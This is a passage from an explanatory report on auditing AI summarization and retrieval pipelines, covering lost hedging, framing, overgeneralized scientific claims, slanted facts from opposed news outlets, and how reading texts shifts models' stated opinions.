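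Within a thread, formal comments were also more likely to be selected, and comments about personal experience were less likely. Popular comments may answer the question more directly, which the audit could not measure. But the main patterns held when the researchers compared only direct replies to the original post, which removes some of that difference.

The writing step then removed most of the remaining personal voice. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the quoted comments to 0.06% of the answers. This change in style also hides how much evidence supports a claim. "I took this drug and felt sick for a week" describes one case, but "this drug can make you feel sick for a week" could be based on one case or many.

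### Tone and framing in news summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often news summaries push a particular interpretation, using 15,499 summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC articles. The human-written summary of one article said that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary said that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

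Three OpenAI models labeled each summary as framed or not framed, and the majority label was used. An expert also labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert about uncertain cases. The majority labels and the expert labels agreed at 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study doesn't show how often the two experts would have agreed when working separately, because they settled the labels together.

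Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert labels to correct the models' count. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labeled framed and in 16.3% of the rest. If the models label 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected estimate is

0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163 ≈ 53%.

Using the same two rates for every system makes the systems look more alike than they are. Even a system that never framed anything would get an estimate of at least 16.3%.

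The human-written summaries had corrected framing rates of about 31% for health and science and 53% for politics. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded both. Models fine-tuned on this collection framed less often than their base versions, so framing isn't an unavoidable result of compressing an article into a sentence.

Alessa and colleagues also report a 21.86% rate of changed framing, but they counted only changes in tone, using GPT-4o-mini to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. In the news interviews, between 9% and 13% of summaries went from negative to neutral and between 7% and 9% went the other way, so the average tone moved much less than a reader might expect from the 21.86% rate.

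Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. More recent evidence suggests that changes in tone depend on the system. Goyal and colleagues found that negative emotion words were 46% more common in Reddit Answers than in the comments it quoted. When GPT-5 answered the same questions from web pages, it used negative emotion words about as often as the comments did, but 22% fewer positive ones.

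### Lost hedging

Huang and colleagues counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without search and 1.5% with it, a drop of 40%. The rate in Google's AI Overviews was 1.0%, 60% lower than GPT-4o-mini's rate without search, but AI Overviews uses a different model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. Perplexity's rate was only about 13% lower than GPT-4o-mini's without search.

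Confident words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, by 30% in GPT-4o-mini with search and 50% in AI Overviews, although the paper's abstract describes confident language as preserved. Tentative words declined even more, so the balance shifted towards confidence.

These figures compare answers with other answers, not with their sources. A model that has just looked up a date can reasonably state it without "perhaps", so a drop in hedging doesn't show that the model removed hedges from the pages it read. Goyal and colleagues compared answers with source comments directly and found that hedging words were 17% more common in Reddit Answers than in the comments.

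Word counts also depend on which words are on the list. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. An auditor who counted only formal hedges could conclude that the summaries had become more cautious.

A better test compares each claim with its rewritten version. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and also rewrite them as news. A sixth model judged which version expressed more certainty. The paraphrases changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and the news versions in 44% to 75%. On these tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it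 about equally often.

Larger models also changed how certain findings sounded, though not all in the same direction. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 32% of them and lowered it for 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it for 15% and lowered it for 31%. A builder therefore can't assume that every summarizer exaggerates, and a correction that suits one model could make another worse.

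Repeated rewriting can distort the text further, which matters in pipelines that summarize summaries. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% of them sounded more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

### Scientific findings that become too broad

A summary can keep a hedge and still extend a finding to people or situations that nobody studied. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the original text, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks at either of two once-weekly doses. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and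 left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the time limit.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity, moved a result from the past to the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B summarized them, between 46 and 93 of the summaries did, depending on the model and prompt. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for doctors.

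The test is strict because, under its tense rule, changing "coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats to "coffee does not" cause them counts as overgeneralizing, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. The study also didn't assess whether other research justified the broader claims.

Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but they may still have been less careful. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries, 40 had broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts.

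Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Removing the randomness from a model's output reduced those odds by 76%, but Belem and colleagues, who tested different models and a different kind of distortion, found that it made changes in certainty more common. A builder should therefore try this setting on the actual task before relying on it.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the problem continues. Belem and colleagues also had models summarize or paraphrase 500 academic abstracts, and the claims became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. They had checked this longer test against human judgments less thoroughly than their single-sentence version. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that three models tended to present clinical trial results favorably, although claims with no basis in the trial record were a worse problem. *Generics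 in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated unqualified scientific claims more highly than either laypeople or experts did, which may be one reason models leave out qualifications.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

The auditor first splits the summary into claims that are each true or false on their own. The first sentence about the street closure contains two, one about the owners' reaction and one about takings. The auditor then looks in the stored article for a passage that supports each claim. It is important to check the article the pipeline used, because a claim can be true and still have no basis in its stated source.

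To find omissions, the auditor makes the reverse comparison, listing the facts in the article that bear on the question and marking which ones the summary kept. This would catch the omission of the 31 shops. An ablation then shows whether omitting a fact changed the model's belief. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that AI literature tools should report how much they removed and how easily a reader can recover it. A pipeline can help by storing the full article and linking each summary sentence to the passage it came from.

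To check hedges, *Possible or Definite?* (2026) first measures how many of the source's findings the summary kept, then how many of those kept their original level of uncertainty. If a set of articles contains 40 hedged findings, and the summaries keep 30 of them but preserve the hedge in only 24, the rates are 75% and 80%, and only 60% of the original findings survive with their hedges intact. Reporting the two rates separately shows whether the summarizer mostly drops uncertain findings or makes them sound certain.

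To compare tone or certainty, the auditor should show a labeler both texts without revealing which is the original. If the labeler is a model, it should see each pair twice, once in each order. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that model judges can favor a text because of its position or because it resembles their own writing.

Human labels can be unreliable. Belem and colleagues measured agreement among 129 people who judged which of two sentences sounded more certain, and it was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, one person's judgments correlated at 0.34 with the consensus of the others, compared with 0.47 for the model judge. A model can therefore match the typical view better than one person does, so a single human labeler is a poor standard and several people should label each item in the sample.

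Automatic checks of factual support also disagree. Goyal and colleagues used two of them to compare 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers with the comments that the system quoted, those it listed, and the closest matches among the rest. One check found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and the other found none for 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims, and those are better to inspect first than either check's full output. Agreement between the checks was 0.42 for quoted comments but only 0.09 for comments retrieved but not shown.

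A human-labeled sample can correct the automatic count, as in the framing benchmark, if it includes both claims the checker flagged and claims it passed. Suppose a checker flags 200 of 1,000 claims. People label a random sample from each group and find that 60% of the sampled flagged claims and 5% of the sampled unflagged claims are unsupported. The estimated number of unsupported claims is 200 × 0.6 + 800 × 0.05 = 160, or 16% of the total. The auditor should draw a new sample for each summarizer, because both percentages depend on how often the summarizer makes unsupported claims and how hard those claims are to detect.

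## Counting slanted facts in answers drawn from opposed outlets

Lai and colleagues tested whether slants cancel out when a model combines one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning article on a political question, as a builder worried about slanted sources might expect. They counted which facts from each article reached the combined answer. On average, the models reproduced a little over half of the neutral facts and a little over half of the slanted ones, so combining the articles did not filter out the slant.

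### From three articles to a list of labeled facts

The researchers started with 3,066 sets of left, center and right articles on the same story from AllSides. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each set and then checked whether each article could answer it alone. This left 1,907 questions and 5,721 articles. Without the check, a side's facts might be missing from an answer because its article didn't address the question. But the check also makes the test simpler than real retrieval, where one side may not have covered the story at all.

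GPT-4o-mini then answered each question three times, using a different article each time. Another model split these answers into about 71,400 single factual statements, and automatic labeling sorted them in two stages.

The first stage looked for each fact in the answers from the other two sides. About 47,000 facts had a match and counted as shared. The second stage took the remaining facts, which appeared on only one side, and estimated whether including each one could sway a reader, given what the other two sides reported. It labeled about 5,200 as slanted and 19,200 as neutral.

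Finally, the model under test received all three articles and wrote a combined answer. The researchers split this answer into facts in the same way and checked which of the labeled facts it contained.

The labels don't quite match the idea of informational bias. For example, every human annotator called "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" slanted, but it is more a judgment than a fact. The automatic labeler's instructions also called for low scores on direct quotations, although Fan and colleagues found nearly half of informational bias inside quotations. The benchmark may therefore miss a lot of slant that comes from choosing whom to quote.

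### How far people agree about slant

Lai and colleagues checked the second stage by having people judge 594 one-sided facts, with five annotators for nearly every fact. Agreement between annotators was 0.46 on one version of kappa, but only 0.24 to 0.30 on three other coefficients.

The versions differ mainly in what they count as chance. On the facts that received only yes-or-no votes, two annotators gave the same label about 73% of the time. If chance agreement between two labels is 50%, kappa is

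(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

But about 74% of the votes were "not slanted". Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 62% of the time, which gives

(0.73 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.29.

The lower figure is the more useful warning for an auditor, because annotators can agree often just by calling most facts neutral.

The automatic labeler's agreement with the majority of annotators was 0.45, compared with 0.35 between one annotator and the other four. The labeler can therefore reasonably replace a single annotator, but a single annotator's label is weak evidence that any particular fact is slanted.

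Totals over thousands of facts are more reliable as long as the mistakes don't favor one side, but sometimes they might. Fan and colleagues noticed that annotators occasionally marked a policy they disagreed with as slant against the politician who supported it.

The totals also depend on the cut-off for calling a fact slanted. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.25 would add 1,731 slanted facts, about a third more, while raising it to 0.35 would remove 809. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing systems than for measuring how slanted any one of them is.

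### Three measures and one invented answer

Suppose the three articles on a question yield 30 different neutral facts and 5 slanted ones, two from the left, one from the center and two from the right. A model's combined answer has 20 facts. Twelve are on the neutral list and two are on the slanted list, one from the left and one from the right. The other six are on neither list, perhaps because the single-article answers left them out or because the model invented them.

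Neutral-fact coverage is the share of the available neutral facts that the answer includes, counting shared facts once:

12 / 30 = 0.40

The bias ratio is the share of the answer's facts that are slanted:

2 / 20 = 0.10

Selective bias is the share of one side's slanted facts that the answer reproduces. Here it is 1/2 for the left, 0/1 for the center and 1/2 for the right.

The answer includes 40% of the neutral facts and 40% of the slanted ones (2 of 5), so the model has treated both kinds alike. The table shows how editing the answer affects the first two measures.

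| Version of the answer | Facts | Neutral | Slanted | Coverage | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Only the slanted facts removed | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Only five main events kept | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Every kind of fact cut by half | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cut by half, both slanted facts kept | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Padded with 20 facts on neither list | 40 | 12 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

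The second and third versions both have a bias ratio of zero, but only the second is an improvement. The third avoids slant by leaving out most of what the reader wanted to know. Slanted facts are often background or side details, so a model that keeps only the main events tends to drop them without detecting any slant. Padding also lowers the bias ratio, although the reader still gets both slanted facts.

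### What the models did

The table shows results for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The margins of error are about 0.01 for coverage, 0.005 for the bias ratio and 0.03 for selective bias.

| Model | Coverage | Bias ratio | Selective bias: left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
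| TxGemma-9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest coverage (0.587) and the highest bias ratio (0.113), but Lai and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it had written the single-article answers.

They say Llama-2-7B has a low bias ratio because it produces fewer facts. That seems doubtful, because in a later comparison on 500 of the questions, its answers averaged 125 words, against 94 for Qwen2-7B. More likely, many of Llama-2-7B's facts were on neither list, as in the padded answer.

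The abstract's claim that these systems "selectively amplify bias from certain political leanings" goes further than the results on both selectivity and amplification. Once duplicates are merged, each question has roughly 21 neutral facts and 2.7 slanted ones, so about 11% of the available facts are slanted. Bias ratios of 0.08 to 0.11 suggest that slanted facts were about as common in the models' answers as in the sources, or slightly less common.

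The evidence for selectivity is also weak. All four models reproduced more of the right's slanted facts than the center's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval for every model includes zero. For Llama-2-7B, which had the largest gap, the interval runs from −1.3 to +7.5 points. If there were no real difference, four independent models would still all lean the same way one time in eight, and these models were not independent because they answered the same questions. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 of the questions, the gap changed sign for two of the three models they tried. They call the pattern a tendency in the paper's main text, which is more careful than the abstract.

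The articles also always appeared in the order left, center, right. If models attend less to the middle of their context, their answers would include fewer facts from the center article regardless of its politics. An auditor can rule this out by shuffling the order.

Newer and larger models were not consistently less biased. On the 500 questions, eight models from the Qwen and Llama families had bias ratios between 0.079 and 0.120. The ratio fell from 0.115 to 0.090 between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but hardly changed between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. It rose from 0.079 in Llama 2 to 0.118 in Llama 3.1. The newest of these models are from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

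Adding a passage from an ordinary web search to the three articles lowered the bias ratio by about one percentage point in the two models tested. This looks like dilution, since the extra passage supplied facts on neither list.

### Four attempts to reduce the slant

Lai and colleagues tried two prompts and two training methods. One prompt described left, center and right reporting and asked for balance, and the other only asked the model to be neutral. Both training methods used pairs of answers in which one reproduced less of the slant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs to train the model to make the less slanted answer more likely. The reinforcement learning method uses the pairs to train a second model to score answers, then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly.

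| Method | Llama-2-7B: coverage | Bias ratio | Qwen2-7B: coverage | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.540 | 0.100 |
| Prompt describing the three leanings | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.448 | 0.071 |
| Prompt asking for neutrality | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.428 | 0.067 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.404 | 0.064 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.206 | 0.024 |

DPO cut the bias ratio to a third of its original value for Llama and a quarter for Qwen, but coverage fell by 22 and 33 percentage points, respectively. The prompts had smaller effects. They lowered Llama's coverage by only one point, which is within the margin of error, so they may have produced a small improvement without reducing coverage. They lowered Qwen's coverage by 9 and 11 points.

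The researchers conclude that the methods worked mainly by making answers shorter. That fits the fall in coverage, but not the selective bias results. After DPO, the two models reproduced 57% to 69% of each side's slanted facts, more than before. An answer that keeps its slanted facts and drops neutral ones should have a higher bias ratio, as in the fifth row of the table of edited answers. With 2.7 slanted facts per question, an answer that reproduced 60% of them would need about 60 facts to have a bias ratio of 0.026, but Qwen2-7B's ordinary answers had about 22.

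Averages over many questions don't have to multiply out exactly, but this mismatch is large. Lai and colleagues also don't report how long the trained models' answers were. So the loss of coverage is better established than the explanation for the lower bias ratio. A builder who tries this kind of training should read a sample of the answers.

### Summaries designed to be neutral or balanced

Earlier researchers trained models to write neutral summaries of opposed articles. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides, each with a neutral summary by an expert. To measure slant, they took the clearly positive or negative words that appeared in a model's summary but not in the expert's, and added up their emotional intensity. A lower total means less slant.

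The original articles scored 10.40, and a model trained on the expert summaries scored 2.53. An older method that selects representative sentences scored 4.76, partly because it copied sentences such as "Democrats are desperate to take down President Donald Trump". Two models trained to summarize several articles at once scored worse, at 7.51 and 8.61, and also added politically loaded content found in none of the sources.

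This measure matched human judgments of which summary was more biased in 80% of 50 comparisons. It detects emotional words but not missing facts. Because it adds up word scores instead of averaging them, it also favors short summaries, much as the bias ratio can.

There is some evidence that summaries can become less slanted without becoming less complete. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, gave models a map of the events in each article. The map linked events that several articles reported and marked those that carried a moral judgment. Adding it to Llama 2's training raised human ratings for avoiding informational bias from 85 to 90 out of 100, and for recovering the articles' content from 74 to 87. GPT-4 without the map recovered the most content (97) but scored only 79 for avoiding informational bias.

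These gains came from older models and a different test, so they don't directly contradict Lai and colleagues' results. But they suggest that showing a model which events only one side reported may work better than telling it to be neutral.

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of summarizing about ten documents that disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether law school is worth it. A model that receives all the documents in one prompt tends to ignore some of them, so the system gives each document its own model call. A planning step first drafts the topics. For each topic, a moderator model then picks the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one. The system organizes the replies into an outline of "yes" and "no" points, and a model writes the summary from that outline.

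On debate questions with three topics, these summaries cited 87% of the documents, compared with 59% when one prompt contained everything. Readers rated their balance 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the single-prompt summaries, and found the two about equally readable. The main drawback is that this method requires more model calls.

Citing a document doesn't show which of its facts the summary used, and this method might add more slanted facts along with the neutral ones. Nobody has scored it on Lai and colleagues' benchmark. Balepur and colleagues limit the method to questions where both answers are equally valid, because it would create false balance on other questions.

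### What "center" means

Keeping only the center article wouldn't guarantee a neutral source. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) warns that a center outlet is only one that doesn't predictably lean left or right. It may publish slanted articles in both directions, leave out important views, or be unreliable. AllSides' *Media Bias* says the ratings reflect the average view of Americans, so the center could be somewhere else in another country or decade. The ratings in Lai and colleagues' benchmark also apply to whole outlets, and any single article may differ from its outlet's usual lean.

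Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are themselves a political position, so an answer that always sides with the center is not neutral.

A model's own label is a poor test of whether an answer is neutral. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to label 12,000 articles divided equally among left, right and center. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All the commercial models chose "center" too often. If an auditor asked one of them whether an answer was slanted, it could call the answer neutral mostly because of this tendency, which is a good reason to count slanted facts instead.

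### When a slanted fact belongs in the answer

Suppose someone asks why a senator switched sides on a drug-pricing bill, and only the right-leaning outlet reports that the senator had bought shares in a drug company a week earlier. This fact could easily sway a reader, and the other two outlets don't mention it, so the benchmark might well label it slanted. But it is also the most useful fact in the three articles, so removing it would make the answer worse even though it would lower the bias ratio.

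The reverse can also happen, because the benchmark never labels a fact as slanted if another side reports it too. An insinuation that two opposed outlets repeat therefore counts as neutral. This rule favors widely copied claims over exclusive reporting.

The weight of evidence is a better guide. A slanted fact belongs in the answer if someone who had read everything would rely on it to answer the question. The share purchase passes this test, but a remark about the senator's expensive house probably doesn't. An auditor can have people sort the slanted facts in a sample of answers into those that help answer the question and those that don't, then report the two counts separately, because only the second should be as low as possible.

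If an answer keeps a slanted fact, it can name the outlet that reported it and mention that the others did not. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend presenting an automatic summary alongside its sources. Both practices help a human reader who can follow the links. They may help less in an automated pipeline, since outlet names made almost no difference to the forecasting system that Lu and Zhang tested.

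## Measuring how reading changes a model's opinions

To measure whether reading changes a model's opinion, an auditor asks the model a question, gives it something to read, and asks again. Counting the slanted facts in an answer doesn't show whether reading them changed the model's opinion. On its own, the before-and-after test overstates the effect, because some answers change for reasons unrelated to what the text says.

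### The before-and-after test and its controls

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions about economic policy, has it read a book that argues for lower taxes, then asks the same questions again. The table gives invented results for this run and two controls.

| What the model read in between | Answers changed | Towards the book's view | Away from it | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
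| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A neutral text of the same length | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The book | 25 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The first row is a repeat, which measures random variation. The second row measures the effect of reading any text at all. The book's arguments therefore account for a net movement of 15 − 2 = 13 answers, about half of the 25 that changed.

The plain repeat matters because a model's answers from separate conversations are often inconsistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave all its answers in one conversation, it broke the rules 10% of the time.

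Asking the question before and after the reading in one conversation creates a different problem, because the model's first answer becomes part of the context for its second. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 statements that contradicted facts it might know. The model accepted 99% of them when they came with the question, but 85% when its own earlier answer was in the conversation. It is therefore better to ask each time in a fresh conversation, and to measure the noise by repeating the question without the reading.

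The neutral text matters because even irrelevant prose can change an answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Adding a short passage about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, an older model. In some newer models, the same passage lowered the share by as much as 39 percentage points. Rewording the question alone changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points, so the auditor should use the same wording each time.

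A neutral text on the same topic can also move opinions. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, had five models choose between options such as remote and office work. Reading neutral text raised the preference for remote work by nearly 8 points. An auditor who compared a model's answers after opinionated texts only with its answers after no text would therefore overstate the effect of arguments for remote work and understate the effect of arguments for the office.

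Comparing two opposed texts with each other avoids this problem because whatever they share cancels out. When Zheng and colleagues replaced a real Reddit opinion with one supporting the other side, the models' choices shifted by 28 points on work, 40 on energy and 56 on housing.

### Political answers before and after reading a book

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested six models before and after reading political texts. They asked each model to support or oppose 51 political positions, such as stricter gun control and free community college. The seven conservative and seven progressive texts included Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*, and each was capped at 80,000 words.

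In the reading condition, the model received a text and summarized the parts that captured its spirit. In the research condition, an agent received only the title, searched the web for material about the work, and wrote a report. The researchers then asked the political questions again.

Separate tasks measured behavior by requiring the model to act. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. GPT-5-mini then judged which political position the action reflected. The table shows how often each model's answers and actions changed.

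| Model | Stated answers: reading | Stated answers: research | Behavior: reading | Behavior: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

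The effect varied widely between texts. Grok 4 changed 51% of its stated answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, but 16% after reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Geng and colleagues suggest that conservative texts had more effect because the models' initial answers were mostly progressive, which left more for a conservative text to change.

Debate changed more answers than reading did. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers after debating another model. But the debates used different questions, which the researchers picked because two models disagreed about them, so those answers may have been easier to change.

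#### How much of the change was noise

Geng and colleagues don't report a control run in which the model read neutral text, or one in which it answered the questions again without reading anything. They tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, but that share can never be negative, so a model that answered a few questions at random could pass the test without reading anything.

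The research condition can roughly substitute for the missing controls. Random variation should affect stated answers about equally in both conditions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated answers after research, so noise probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. By the same reasoning, noise could explain more of the changes in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose figures were 12.2% and 10.1%.

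The behavior results are harder to interpret. GPT-5's actions changed almost as often after research as after reading, and Grok 4's changed slightly more often after research. If the reading caused these changes, a long book should probably have had more effect than a short report. Noise in the tasks or in GPT-5-mini's judgments would explain the pattern at least as well as the reading would.

#### Which part of the text mattered

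Geng and colleagues also hid the sentences most closely related to each question. On a smaller set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text, and between 83% and 90% with up to 200 of those sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information on a topic.

The reverse test weakens that conclusion. When Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences, it again changed 90% of its answers, so those sentences alone were enough to produce the effect. The method also picks sentences by embedding similarity, which can miss an argument that applies to gun control without mentioning guns.

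### Why a model's own research had less effect

Geng and colleagues note that research agents often save short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents, partly because of copyright restrictions. Length probably affects how much a model's opinions change. When they varied the amount models read from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), longer portions of conservative texts generally changed more answers, while most of the change from progressive texts came early.

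The content also differed. The agent's task was to research a book, not the political questions, and a search for *Capital* is likely to find biographies, reviews and criticism as well as Marx's own arguments. The agent may therefore have read several views, while the model in the reading condition read only the author's.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the model a summary of the book that is the same length as the agent's report. If the summary changed as few answers as the research did, length would be the likely reason. If it changed many more, the likely reason would be the mix of views.

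Until someone runs that experiment, the results are weak evidence that letting a model choose its own sources protects it. An agent that researches a leading question may well find a less balanced set of pages. The study also doesn't cover the usual input to a news pipeline, which is a dozen short articles by different writers, or measure how long the changes last.

Newer models can still be very sensitive to short texts. Zheng and colleagues gave eight models 24 workplace decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. Without any reading, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50% of the time. After reading a short account of problems such as defects or delays, it did so less than 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 41% to less than 1% after a negative account, and to 83% after an account of things going well. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning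 in these commercial models. In the one open model they tested with and without reasoning, reasoning increased the effect of positive accounts.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A model that has read a document can answer from it or from what it learned in training. Early experiments seemed to give conflicting results about which it usually does. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name in an existing passage, which left the rest inconsistent with the new name. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

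Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 facts, mostly about creative works, pairing each with a one-sentence statement that contradicted it. The table shows how often the models followed the false statement.

| Model | Statement comes with the question | Model has already answered: obscure subject | Model has already answered: famous subject | Prompt says to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
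| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The instruction in the prompt made the biggest difference. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the facts, in which the prompt also warned that the document might contain errors. When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false statement every time. Many RAG systems give such an instruction to stop the model from making things up, but it may also stop the model from rejecting a false source.

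These percentages overstate how often a document replaced correct knowledge. Without any document, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct answer for the document to replace. That probably also explains part of the gap between obscure and famous subjects.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes research in which context was least persuasive on changeable or disputed facts. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted persuasion better than fame did. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect, but used stable facts, such as who directed a film. If the earlier result holds for current models, it is a problem for retrieval, because changeable facts are the ones a model most needs to look up.

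### Chatbots that rejected false stories

Models don't accept everything they find on the web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

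Six chatbots with web access and four search engines received the 30 questions. The chatbots debunked the stories in about three-quarters of cases, and all six rejected the premise about the monastery. They failed to challenge a story less often than the search engines did, even though the scoring was generous to the search engines, which failed only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

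The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories overall, but left stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary search results did. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that the questions didn't represent normal use and that many "failed" answers included useful context.

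Better sources don't seem to explain the chatbots' advantage. The chatbots generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Sometimes they openly assessed a source in their answers. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media.

The test doesn't show how the chatbots would have done without accurate reports to read. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An auditor could test this by removing the fact-checks from the retrieved documents and asking the same questions again.

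The result may not extend to other languages and products either. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek cited Russian state media to support the false claim when asked about the same petition in Mandarin. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is a different failure from believing a bad source.

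### Retrieved text and social stereotypes

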